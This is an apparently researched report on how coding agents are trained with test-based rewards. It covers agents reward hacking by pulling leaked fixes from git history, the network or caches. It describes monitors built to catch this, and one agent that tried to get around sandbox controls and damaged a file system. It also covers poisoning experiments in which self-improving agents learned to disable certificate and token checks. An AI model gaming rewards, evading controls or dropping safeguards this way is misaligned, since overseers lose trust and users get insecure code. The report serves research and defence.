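Xiaomi also revises or removes tests that enforce requirements missing from the task description. This avoids penalizing the model for failing to meet requirements it wasn't given. But bug reports seldom mention security requirements that everyone takes for granted, so this rule could remove a useful security test.

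### Ready-made tasks from an open registry

A developer can also skip these steps and install tasks that someone else has packaged. Prime Intellect, a company that builds open tools for training models, runs a public registry of such tasks called the Environments Hub. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes each entry as an installable Python module containing the tasks, the procedure for attempting them and the functions that compute the reward. A researcher can upload a module and use it in training immediately, without changing the training software.

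A module's author therefore writes both the questions and the scoring. Developers can pin the version they install and test it separately first, so they don't have to accept later changes unseen. Prime Intellect's maths, science, logic and web-search modules for INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model, carry the company's name, but most of their problems come from other groups' datasets. The company's software tasks can use the SWE-smith and R2E-Gym formats, and it hosts more than 20,000 container images with GitHub projects already installed.

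Developers commonly reuse public task collections. The Qwen Team built on several, including SWE-smith and SWE-rebench, and Xiaomi also draws on public sets. An unnoticed flaw in a popular collection could therefore end up in the training of several companies' models. These developers do filter the tasks they take, but mostly to check that the tasks work and match their tests.

### From test results to a training signal

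For each task, the model receives the bug report and the container and makes several separate attempts. Xiaomi runs 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 in total, for every update of the model. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses eight attempts per task. When an attempt ends, the tests run on the changed code. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise.

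What matters for training is how an attempt did compared with the others on the same task. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), expresses this as an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, mean(r) is the average reward in the group, and std(r) is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes the model's choices in an attempt more likely if that attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

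Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the file-name bug and two pass. One makes the safeguard more exact, as the real contributor did. The other deletes the safeguard, so the library serves "report..final.pdf" along with any other file a visitor requests. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the (population) standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each failure gets a normalized reward of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, so training reinforces the insecure fix as strongly as the sound one.

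Developers vary the formula, but the variations do not separate the two fixes either.

| Method | Each passing fix | Each failure |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with division by the standard deviation | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Reward minus the group average, Xiaomi's starting point | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Reward minus the average of the other seven attempts, as in MACO-RL | 0.86 | −0.29 |

Training treats each passing attempt equally, so a type of fix that appears in more of them receives more encouragement in total. If four of the eight attempts had passed and three of those had deleted the safeguard, each of the four would have an advantage of 1, and deletion would receive three times the total encouragement of the sound fix. A careless habit that the model already has, perhaps from public code, could therefore grow stronger without anyone tampering with the tests. Researchers have begun to measure how often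 wrong fixes pass the tests in practice.

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Developers therefore prefer tasks the model solves only some of the time. Zhang and colleagues give the most weight to tasks with a recent success rate of two in eight, as in the example, and reserve separate shares of training for unsolved and older tasks.

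A test suite can cover security if someone writes tests for it. The Qwen Team did this for a separate set of short exercises, in which the model wrote secure code or repaired vulnerabilities. Its code had to meet both functional and security requirements. For tasks taken from repositories, security coverage depends much more on what the project's developers thought to test.

Xiaomi has done the most to distinguish between fixes that pass. For most coding tasks where some attempts pass and others fail, a grading agent compares all the attempts and ranks the passing ones on qualities such as precision, restraint and unintended effects. The system then moves some of the advantage from the weaker fixes to the better ones, keeping the total unchanged unless a cap on the adjustment applies. In the example, if the grader gives the sound fix a quality factor of 1 and the careless one a factor of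 0.5, their advantages change from 0.75 each to 1.0 for the sound fix and 0.5 for the careless one.

The careless fix still has a positive advantage, so training encourages it, but less strongly. A second, stricter method is used for some tasks that the model usually solves. It multiplies the test reward by two quality scores, so a poor fix's reward can fall below the group average, in which case training makes that fix less likely.

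Xiaomi's audits suggest that this extra grading matters. Models trained without the online comparison increasingly suppressed error messages, added speculative code and relaxed validation (the checks a program makes on its input). The developers attribute this to pressure to pass more tests. They don't report how often models relaxed validation, and doing so doesn't always create a security hole. But it closely resembles deleting the safeguard, and it happened without an attacker.

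### Answers taken from the environment

The fix for many of these tasks is already public, and agents learned to find it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. The copied fix may be good code, but training has rewarded the model for looking up the answer instead of repairing the bug.

The simplest leak is in the repository itself. Git, which records a project's history, may keep versions from after the repair in the agent's copy. The Qwen Team removed the links, branches and tags that led to these versions, but later in training, agents reconnected their copies to GitHub or downloaded the missing history with other tools.

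The team then blocked any command that combined a repository's address with one of several download tools. It inspected trajectories by hand and found that the block had effectively eliminated the problem.

*The Verification Horizon*, a later report by the Qwen Team, examined another model, Qwen-Turbo, in containers that already had several protections. Agents searched the repository's history in 21.11 per cent of attempts, but these attempts passed slightly less often than average, which suggests that the cleaned history no longer helped much. Agents retrieved a published solution in only 4.32 per cent of attempts, but 72.34 per cent of those passed, compared with 59.99 per cent overall.

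The team then added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and penalises suspicious searches. Between rounds of training, a reviewing agent looks for new tricks and the team updates the monitor to catch them. Across three benchmarks of real software issues, the share of attempts that passed but triggered the monitor fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. However, the same monitor was used both to penalise attempts and to measure the results, so a shortcut it could not detect would count as a legitimate pass.

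Zhang and colleagues, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei, found copying on a larger scale in CodeWorld, their set of tasks in which a model adds whole features to existing projects. In one early training run, agents exploited exposed copies of the solution in 12.33 per cent of all attempts and in 42.84 per cent of those that earned a reward. The agents recovered the code from build folders, duplicate source directories, package archives and installation caches.

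The difficulty of the tasks is one likely reason for the gap between the two figures. In the initial screening, a model failed all eight attempts on about 82 per cent of the tasks, so copying was one of the few ways to succeed. The group-relative formula can make this worse by giving rarer successes a larger advantage. If only one of eight attempts passes, and it does so by copying, its advantage is about 2.65, compared with 1.73 for each passing attempt when two pass.

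The researchers removed the leaked copies and the revealing Git history. They also protected the test files and restored them before grading, so an agent could not earn the reward by editing the tests.

Xiaomi's agents searched more widely. Some downloaded a corrected source file from the project's public repository or copied the entire current version. Others read the discussion of the original bug. One agent working on the testing tool pytest installed a newer release of pytest and read the fix there. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek's agents did much the same and also scanned the network for reachable copies of package registries.

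Agents can thus bring outside software into a task after its developers have checked the container. An attacker-controlled package could enter the same way, although these agents installed genuine releases to read them.

Xiaomi responded at several stages:

- During midtraining, the model saw examples of its own earlier cheating, followed by a correction.
- Before reinforcement learning, the developers deleted later Git history, build leftovers and revealing caches, and cut containers off from sites that might hold the fix.
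- A dedicated "hack agent" searched the containers for remaining leaks. It found many that the developers had missed, and they repeated the cleaning until it found no more.
- During training, the developers audited attempts regularly, and the grading agent set the reward to zero when it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked answer.

Confirmed cases stayed below 2 per cent of attempts throughout the final run. As with the Qwen monitor, the true rate could be higher, because the figure includes only cases the grader could confirm.

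DeepSeek sets network access separately for each task. A container can, for example, have access to PyPI but not to npm, and its permissions can change during the task. Other controls keep agents away from the system's logs and internal messages, where some had looked for answers or tried to forge user requests. One agent tried to get around these controls and damaged the file system badly enough to shut it down. Huang and colleagues describe the controls as only a partial solution.

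Most of these protections concern where an agent got its answer. The attempt that deleted the file-name safeguard used no leaked history and no network connection, so a monitor that checks only for copied answers would count it as a legitimate success.

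## Insecure fixes that passing tests already reward

In the file-name example, a fix that deleted a safeguard passed every test. To learn how often this happens in practice, researchers check whether patches (changes to a project's code) that passed their tests were correct. *The Verification Horizon* treats reward hacking as a special case of this wider problem, in which tests accept an incorrect solution. A gap in the tests is enough to cause it, even without an attacker or cheating.

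### Patches that pass without solving the task

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) began with 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark of real GitHub issues from Python projects, and the Verified version keeps tasks that passed human screening for vague descriptions and unfair tests. All 49 tasks came from two projects, the astronomy library Astropy and the web framework Django.

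For each task, Rajan gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and had it propose up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran 127 of these patches in the tasks' containers, and 25 passed, on 14 tasks.

A passing patch may be correct, since the model may have solved the task despite its instructions. Rajan compared each one with the reference fix, first by its text and then by its behaviour. To compare behaviour, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran the script once on the patch and twice on the reference fix, to discard inputs whose results varied by chance. On three of the 14 tasks, every passing patch was the reference fix itself. That left 11 tasks, or 22.4 per cent, whose tests accepted a patch that behaved differently. One such patch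 supplied the settings for an encrypted database connection only when it recognised the values used in the test.

The share rose to 57.8 per cent, averaged over three runs, when a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, searched for patches. The tests had not changed, so the rate depends on the searching model as much as on the tests. It also depends on what counts as wrong, because a patch that differs from the reference fix may be a valid alternative. The rates fall to 8.2 per cent for the older model and 21.8 per cent for the newer one if we count only differences on inputs that the issue describes. Sonnet 5.5's overall rate was 32.0 per cent when it could not see any of the reference fix, a condition closer to that of a model in training.

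These figures show what can pass the tests when a model tries to beat them. Ordinary attempts produce far fewer confirmed cases. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9 per cent, under a strict rule that required three separate model reviews to agree. Rajan notes that another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5 per cent of passing attempts on the same benchmark, using different models and a different rule.

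### Wrong fixes in published training data

Rajan then made the same comparison on data already used to train a model. SWE-smith released 5,016 trajectories that had been used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, and included only those whose patches passed the tests. The model learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the tests still determined which behaviour it imitated.

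Rajan recovered the patches from 3,973 trajectories, excluded those identical to the reference fix, and tested one per task in 12 repositories. Of the 873 patches with a clear result, 530 behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input, and 169 did so on a case that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 against written criteria and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, 91 to be harmless differences, such as a different order of results, and 18 to be unclear.

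The 60 wrong fixes are 6.9 per cent of the 873. A second model that had not seen the first verdicts agreed on 56 of them and marked another 32 as wrong. The estimate is therefore 6.4 per cent if both reviews must mark a fix as wrong, and 10.5 per cent if either is enough. The rate for all the trajectories would probably be slightly lower, because the sample left out patches identical to the reference fix, which were about 7 per cent of the patches recovered.

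One of the wrong fixes concerned OAuth, a standard that lets one service use a person's account on another without learning the password. OAuth's token endpoint is the server address that issues the digital keys for this access. In the reference version, the endpoint checks that a request arrived over an encrypted connection (HTTPS) and that its sender signed it by an approved method. The patch dropped both checks and still passed the tests.

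Without the first check, the server could issue a key over a connection that other people can read. Without the second, it could accept a type of signature that its operator had ruled out. An honest photo-printing site would work the same either way, because its requests would already meet both conditions. This is the same kind of omission as the disabled certificate check, and although no one had planted it, it was among the examples that SWE-agent-LM-32B learned to imitate.

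Most of the wrong fixes Rajan describes are not security faults, and the audit gives no separate count of those that are. Three of the patches are bad examples for a model to learn from but would not give an intruder access. One made an exception for the exact data path in the test. Another recognised the test's random-number seeds and returned answers from a prepared table. The third loaded only 400 of the 589 language modules that a syntax-highlighting tool should have found.

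R2E-Gym's released trajectories gave a similar rate. Rajan checked 485 patches from five repositories, and the first model review judged 26 (5.4 per cent) to be wrong. With one of these patches, a web application sent a cookie to every subdomain of a site, despite a setting meant to prevent this. Cookies often hold proof that a user has logged in, so sending one too widely can expose it to sites that other people run.

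The rate was lower in Open-SWE-Traces, a newer collection from NVIDIA. Of 384 rewarded attempts with a clear result, Rajan's pipeline judged nine, or 2.3 per cent, to be wrong fixes. In two of these cases, the original pull request had bundled several changes, and the tests covered only the parts unrelated to the issue, so a patch could ignore the issue and still earn the full reward. The review was stricter than the one for SWE-smith, so the lower rate does not show that the newer data is cleaner.

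Claude models made every judgement about whether a training patch was wrong, and no person labelled any of the cases. The repositories from SWE-smith and R2E-Gym were also not a random sample. The audit's firmest finding is that the patches and the reference fixes gave different results when Rajan ran them. It is less certain whether a given difference means the patch was wrong.

The audit could also miss many security faults. Rajan's reviewers saw only patches that differed on a case the issue describes, and issues seldom mention the safeguards that a fix should leave alone. In the file-name example, the careless fix and the sound one differ only on requests for files outside the folder, which the issue does not mention. Even if Rajan's script had tried such a request, the careless fix would have been among the 361 SWE-smith patches that differed only on other inputs, which no one reviewed.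 A weakness in the reference fix itself would not appear as a difference.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, used a rule that comes closer to catching a deleted safeguard. They studied SWE-Gym, another collection of training tasks made from GitHub pull requests. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models from different companies both judged it incorrect and a script then showed that it broke something that used to work, whether or not the issue mentioned it. The script had to give the same result on the original code and the reference fix but a different one on the patch.

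By this rule, 26.1 per cent of 1,854 distinct passing patches were wrong, and the models could not agree that a further 37.3 per cent were correct. The patches came from a model with 9 billion parameters that had not yet trained on the tasks, which may partly explain why the rate is so much higher than Rajan's. Another reason is that Rajan did not count damage outside the cases in the issue. Two of the researchers reviewed 15 of the supposedly wrong patches without seeing the verdicts. One considered 10 incorrect, and the other 12. That supports the general finding but suggests that the 26.1 per cent includes some acceptable patches. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the patches weakened security.

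### Writing better tests

Developers increasingly ask language models to write additional tests that would reject wrong fixes. When Rajan tried this on the SWE-bench Verified tasks, 65 of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result (61.9 per cent) wrongly rejected the reference fix. Some imported a module from the wrong place, and one expected a function to do the opposite of what its documentation describes. In training, such tests would penalise the correct solution.

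Another model's verdicts on whether a test would block a particular wrong patch were not reliable enough to replace running the test. Rajan could check 61 of the model's positive verdicts by running the code, and 31 were correct. In one set-up, seven of eight weak tasks were repaired according to the model, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. No set-up produced more than two confirmed repairs. In the first version of the audit, Rajan relied on the model's verdicts and reported nine of 11 tasks as repaired, but has since corrected that result.

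Repairs worked much better when Rajan started from a known wrong patch and kept a new test only if the reference fix passed it and the wrong patch failed it. A second pass through SWE-smith's trajectories had raised the number of confirmed wrong fixes from 60 to 324, and 290 of them now have such a test. All nine confirmed wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces have one too. The whole Open-SWE-Traces audit cost $2.51, so any developer could afford to check a sample of training data.

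But a test written against one wrong patch may still accept a different one. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2, a harder benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then let Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 tasks in the new version, and it found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of them. One of these patches added a security option meant to reject dangerous arguments, but it rejected only the two that the tests tried.

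### Security flaws in working code

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested for security flaws directly in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, using SusVibes, a benchmark they built from 186 features in real Python projects. Each feature originally contained a vulnerability that someone later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention security. They then ran separate tests for function and security, and people checked that each security test targeted a real security property rather than one way of writing the code.

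The best-performing combination, the SWE-agent framework with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code on 57 per cent of the tasks, but its code both worked and was secure on only 11.8 per cent, so 79.3 per cent of its working solutions were vulnerable. Giving agents hints about the likely weakness did not solve the problem and lowered the share of working solutions by about seven percentage points.

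Newer models write working code far more often, but they haven't closed the gap between working code and secure code. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, using one agent framework, passed the functional tests on 93.01 per cent of the SusVibes tasks, but its success rate on the security tests was only 28.49 per cent.

These rates do not apply to programming in general, because Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had already got wrong. They accepted a task only if the old, vulnerable code passed all the functional tests and failed the security tests. A developer who based the reward on the functional tests alone would therefore have given the vulnerable code full marks on all 186 tasks, even though the tasks average about 67 functional tests each.

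Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) studied a broader sample of more than 20,000 SWE-bench issues, not selected for security content. They had Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, write a fix for each issue and compared its fixes with the developers'. They also examined published patches from four agents and new patches from GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model, for the 2,294 issues in SWE-bench's test set.

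To count only new flaws, the researchers ran three static analysis tools (CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit) on the files before and after each change. They kept a file for review only if at least two tools reported a new problem in it. One researcher then read every remaining warning and discarded those that posed no plausible threat, such as problems in temporary files.

| Source of the patches | Issues | Warnings left after the two-tool rule | Confirmed by hand |
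|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | About 21,000 | 185 | 135 |
| Developers | About 21,000 | 17 | 12 |
| OpenHands (agent) | 2,294 | 195 | 44 |
| SWE-agent (agent) | 2,294 | 54 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover (agent) | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb (agent) | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 6 | 3 |
| Developers, test set only | 2,294 | 3 | 2 |

Llama 3.3 introduced about 11 times as many confirmed vulnerabilities as the developers. For example, when asked to strengthen password protection, the model replaced a method designed for passwords with a faster one that makes passwords easier to guess. Most of OpenHands' 44 vulnerabilities came from three issues in which the agent made very large changes. The other agents introduced too few vulnerabilities for a meaningful comparison.

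The 11-to-1 ratio is less solid than it looks because it depends heavily on the two-tool rule. Before any filtering, the tools produced nearly as many warnings about the developers' code (1,398) as about Llama's (1,440). When Sajadi and colleagues checked 60 of the warnings the rule had excluded, they found six real problems, four of them in developers' code. The sample is too small to correct the ratio, but it confirms that the method misses flaws in both the developers' and Llama's code.

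The study also counts flaws in all patches, so it doesn't measure how often *passing* patches are vulnerable. The four agents had resolved only between 22 and 34 per cent of the issues. On ordinary bug reports, these tools and rules find a new vulnerability in well under 1 per cent of Llama's patches, whereas most of the working solutions in SusVibes are vulnerable. The difference is probably because few ordinary tasks involve security and the scanners have limited coverage.

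In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security-related Python tasks to seven agent frameworks and obtained 1,030 usable results. They counted only patches that were valid code and passed the available functional checks. They then checked these for flaws using Bandit and their own risk score, which rises when outside input and a dangerous operation, such as running a system command, occur in the same patch.

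These tools flagged 252 patches. A researcher reviewed them manually and removed 82 as false alarms. The team calls the remaining 170 silent failures, including 39 with a partial defence that an attacker might still get around. A second researcher independently classified 35 of the cases and agreed substantially, but not completely, with the first.

In nearly half of the silent failures (82), the agent left out a protection that the task called for. Often it renamed variables or added a length check but kept the dangerous operation. In another 52, the agent introduced a new vulnerability, such as a password written into the code. In the remaining 36, it added a defence that was too weak. In some of the frameworks, a second agent reviewed the code but rarely caught the flaw.

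All seven frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents. The researchers also chose some tasks to find more examples of particular failures. The study is more useful for the kinds of flaw it identifies. Even when the task was to write secure code or repair a known vulnerability, some patches passed functional checks but left the weakness in place.

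*When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) showed that an outsider could use misleading issue reports to lead repair agents to write patches that fixed the reported bug and passed the tests but contained a vulnerability. Like prompt injection, this attack doesn't change the model itself.

### Flaws copied from surrounding code

Agents can also pick up insecure code from the project they are working on. In the ETH Zurich study *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the existing code, so any difference in the results can be attributed to that code.

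The first experiment had 96 tasks, made up of 24 web applications in each of four programming frameworks. An agent had to write a new application in a folder beside up to five finished ones, which it did not need. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each finished application. They tested the new application's functions and then attacked it with working exploits.

Compared with having no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the share of applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. Both effects were modest, and insecure neighbours made little consistent difference when their flaws were of a kind that could not occur in the new application.

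The second experiment used real projects in C and C++, where a missing size check can let a program read or write the wrong part of memory. The researchers removed code at the site of a known vulnerability and asked an agent to fill the gap. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary check in one version and lacked it in the other.

The gap was much larger in the C and C++ projects. Across five models, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 points lower when the similar code was insecure than when it was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91 to 42 per cent. The contrast with the web applications is partly due to using secure code, rather than no code, as the baseline. With the same baseline, the gap in the first experiment was 7.8 points. The researchers suggest that agents copied more in the C and C++ projects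 because they had to study the surrounding code to complete the task.

The second experiment also tested less strictly whether the code worked. A solution counted as working if the project could be built, and as secure if one known malicious input no longer caused a crash. The 20 tasks come from only five projects, and the researchers chose places where there was similar code to copy. The 35-point gap therefore shows how strong the effect can be when conditions favour it, but not how often it occurs in everyday work.

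When agents wrote vulnerable C or C++ code, the researchers asked them afterwards whether it contained any bugs. On average, the three models tested identified the specific flaw in 69.9 per cent of cases. When asked separately to explain their choices, they said in 76.5 per cent of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Explanations given after the fact may not describe what produced the code, but these agree with the experiment.

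Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user of the flaw unprompted in 11.8 per cent of its vulnerable solutions and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9 per cent, while the other three models never did. The models could usually recognise the mistake when asked about it but did not apply that knowledge while writing, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain most of the flaws.

Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or reminding them about security in general, only narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. In the web applications, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code, which suggests that agents relied less on all existing code rather than learning to pick out the bad examples.

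Sun and colleagues did not study deliberate attacks or train any models. They recommend that developers train models on many tasks where the existing code is vulnerable, so that models learn when not to follow it. That would help only if the reward depended on security, because tests that check only functionality could reward an agent for copying the flaw.

### From rewarded patches to habits

None of these studies measured whether rewarding insecure patches makes a model write insecure code on other tasks. That is an inference, based mainly on the reward formula, which reinforces passing attempts whether or not they are secure.

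These errors may matter more than random mistakes in the reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program on every attempt. Random errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, but the errors the paper describes always favour the same wrong solution. If the tests for many tasks overlook the same kind of safeguard, their errors would all favour code that lacks it.

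The strength of that push would depend on the tasks. In a general collection, a minority of the rewarded patches are wrong and an even smaller minority appear to have security faults, so sound patches would greatly outnumber flawed ones. On security-sensitive tasks, insecure patches could outnumber secure ones. If a model's passing attempts at such a task split the way working solutions did in SusVibes, training would reward nearly four insecure attempts for every secure one.

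Models probably also learn some flaws more readily than others. A patch that recognises one test's random seeds is of little use in another project, although it might encourage a more general habit of tailoring code to tests. A missing check on a connection or a file name is easier to repeat, because thousands of programs need the same check. Xiaomi found that its models increasingly relaxed validation during training, which fits this account, but the company did not trace the change to particular patches.

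However, Zhang and colleagues added tests to SWE-Gym that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches, trained a model on the improved tasks, and found no detectable change in its scores on new tasks. But those scores count solved issues, so the model could have become more or less careful about security without its scores changing.

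## Experiments in which poisoned feedback taught insecure behaviour

The leaky tests in the previous section were accidental, but in a handful of experiments researchers have deliberately tampered with the feedback and measured how the system behaved afterwards. The most direct result comes from agents that rewrite their own instructions while the underlying model stays the same. Other experiments changed a model's weights, but they used votes from users, short problems or recorded trajectories. None of them tested an attacker who controls only some of the repository tasks in a training set.

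### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

A self-modifying coding agent attempts a set of practice tasks, reviews the results, and changes its own tools or standing instructions to improve. Roesner and Kohno asked what happens to such an agent if an attacker supplies the practice tasks (*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, 2026). Their title refers to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Thompson's compiler inserted a backdoor into each new version of itself, even when the source code was clean.

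The attacker in these experiments, like someone who publishes training environments, controls the tasks and the tests that score them but cannot alter the agent or its model.

The main benchmark had five short exercises in which the agent wrote a Python function to fetch something over HTTPS. The test servers presented certificates that no trusted authority had issued, so a function that verified certificates failed the tests. This puts much more pressure on the agent to write insecure code than ordinary leaky tests like those in the file-name example, which gave the secure and insecure fixes the same score. A clean version of the same exercises used trusted certificates.

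After several rounds of self-improvement, called generations, each agent wrote code for ten new tasks, three times each. The tasks involved ordinary public sites with valid certificates, so the agent had no reason to switch off certificate verification. Roesner and Kohno counted how many of each agent's 30 solutions switched it off anyway.

The experiments tested three published systems. One was Hyperagents, a general self-improving agent, run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was a leading model in late 2025 but is well behind today's best. In both poisoned runs, by the second or third generation the agent had written itself an instruction to disable certificate checks, and the final agent disabled them in all 30 solutions. Two runs on the clean exercises produced only harmless workflow advice and no insecure solutions, so the poisoned exercises caused the change.

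| System | Model | Insecure solutions out of 30, poisoned runs | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | None reported |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered by the researchers | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
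| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | None reported |

SICA's behaviour went beyond the instructions it wrote for itself. With Sonnet 4.5, for example, its instructions were to provide a way to turn verification off "when needed", but it then turned verification off in every solution.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to attack. Its built-in prompt asks for general improvements to the agent's coding ability and discourages changes aimed at particular tasks. In early trials, the system never wrote the kind of tool the attack depended on. Roesner and Kohno got further only after they rewrote part of that prompt themselves, which an attacker in their scenario could not do. The last three rows of the table therefore describe the altered system, not the original. The designers wrote the prompt to stop agents from overfitting to a benchmark, so its protection against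 poisoning seems to have been accidental.

Even the altered version adopted the insecure behaviour with only one of three models. In one of its two runs, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote a tool that disabled verification by default, but it never used the tool. Sonnet 4.5 wrote tools that were safe by default and failed most of the poisoned exercises as a result. Sonnet 4.5 did adopt the insecure behaviour under the other two systems, so its resistance here cannot be attributed to the model alone.

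Of the five weaknesses Roesner and Kohno first considered, only the one involving the certificate check could be taught reliably. Three failed quick preliminary tests on the altered Darwin Gödel Machine. Another, a backdoor in code that handles records, mostly failed because the models treated it as a quirk of one data source.

Two later attempts partly succeeded. One concerned the unsafe loading of configuration files, and the other concerned JSON Web Tokens, which are signed pieces of data that a website can use to confirm, for instance, who has logged in. If code skips the signature check, an attacker can forge the tokens. The poisoned agents attempted 16 new tasks three times each. The altered Darwin Gödel Machine skipped the check in 43 of its 48 solutions, Hyperagents in 35 and SICA in 15. None of them had skipped it before the poisoning.

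### Transfer to larger tasks

The ten certificate tasks resembled the exercises that had taught the agents to disable certificate verification, so Roesner and Kohno also wrote five tasks in which the HTTPS connection was incidental, such as looking up a city's coordinates or downloading a user's picture. Both Hyperagents runs disabled verification in all 15 solutions, whether or not the description mentioned HTTPS. The agents built on Qwen3.5 did so in 13 to 15 solutions when the description mentioned HTTPS and in 10 to 14 when only the web address showed it.

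One of the five tasks was to install a package. If the model's program omitted or weakened the certificate check, an impostor could supply a hostile package even though the program asked for the right one by name.

Mentioning security in the task's name did not reliably prevent insecure behaviour. A poisoned Hyperagents agent still disabled verification when asked to write a function called "secure_fetch", although all the agents taught to skip token signature checks behaved safely on tasks with similar names.

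In early trials, Sonnet 4.5 also recovered the hidden tests and the reference solution from the repository's history, much as the Qwen Team's agents had during reinforcement learning. In a poisoned benchmark, the reference solution is insecure, so an agent that is good at finding answers may be easier to mislead. Roesner and Kohno closed this leak before the main experiments.

### Reviewers that approved the change

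SICA has a safeguard of sorts, a committee of three language-model reviewers that considers each change before it takes effect. In the Qwen3.5 runs, all three endorsed disabling the check everywhere. They flagged complexity and testing as concerns, and treated the change itself as a way to raise the score.

In the Sonnet 4.5 run, the agent identified its own instruction as a "security anti-pattern" without help and proposed to limit it. The committee replied only that the guidance should be simpler, and the instruction stayed as it was. None of the three systems' self-improvement prompts mentions security.

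Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer, instructed to veto anything that raised a security issue. It approved the first proposal, reasoning that the exception applied only to test environments, and half of the new agent's solutions were vulnerable. In the next generation, it objected that the proposal traded security for benchmark scores, and all the solutions after that were safe. This was a single experiment with one model, but a reviewer that the score can influence is a weak safeguard. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that ignores the score.

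### Attempts to remove the habit

Thompson's compiler kept its backdoor even when someone rebuilt it from clean code. To test whether the agents' insecure behaviour would also persist, Roesner and Kohno took one poisoned agent from each system and let it keep improving itself for another four to ten generations, on four different sets of tasks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions to the original neutral tasks were insecure afterwards.

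| Tasks used for further improvement | Altered Darwin Gödel Machine (Qwen3.5) | SICA (Qwen3.5) | Hyperagents (Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned exercises again | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean version of the exercises | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Exercises written to penalise this particular flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean exercises had little effect because an agent that skips verification passes them too. The security benchmark's failure is more surprising. Its certificate task never mentions HTTPS, a cue the agents' bad habit often depended on. The agents passed the task about half the time because the habit did not come up, and they kept disabling verification wherever HTTPS did appear.

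Only exercises designed with knowledge of the poison made a large difference. Even then, only Hyperagents dropped the insecure instruction completely. SICA kept a milder version that allowed the check to be turned off in certain cases. The Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a second, safe tool but left the old one in place and sometimes still used it. A defender who does not know what the attacker taught would have trouble writing such exercises.

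A much simpler remedy in this setting is to read the agent's files. Everything the agents learned was stored as plain instructions or short pieces of code, and Roesner and Kohno expect that ordinary code scanning would easily catch agents as blatant as these. The models' weights never changed, and with their original instructions the same models had not disabled verification in any of the larger tasks. So the experiments show that a model can draw a bad general lesson from poisoned rewards and write it down for later use, but not that reinforcement learning would store the same lesson in a model's parameters, where nobody could read or delete it.

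The attacker also had an unusual advantage, because every exercise in the benchmark was poisoned. The owner of one repository might supply only a few tasks out of tens of thousands. Roesner and Kohno did not test a mixture of poisoned and clean exercises, and they leave open whether poisoning such a small share would work.

### Votes from ordinary users

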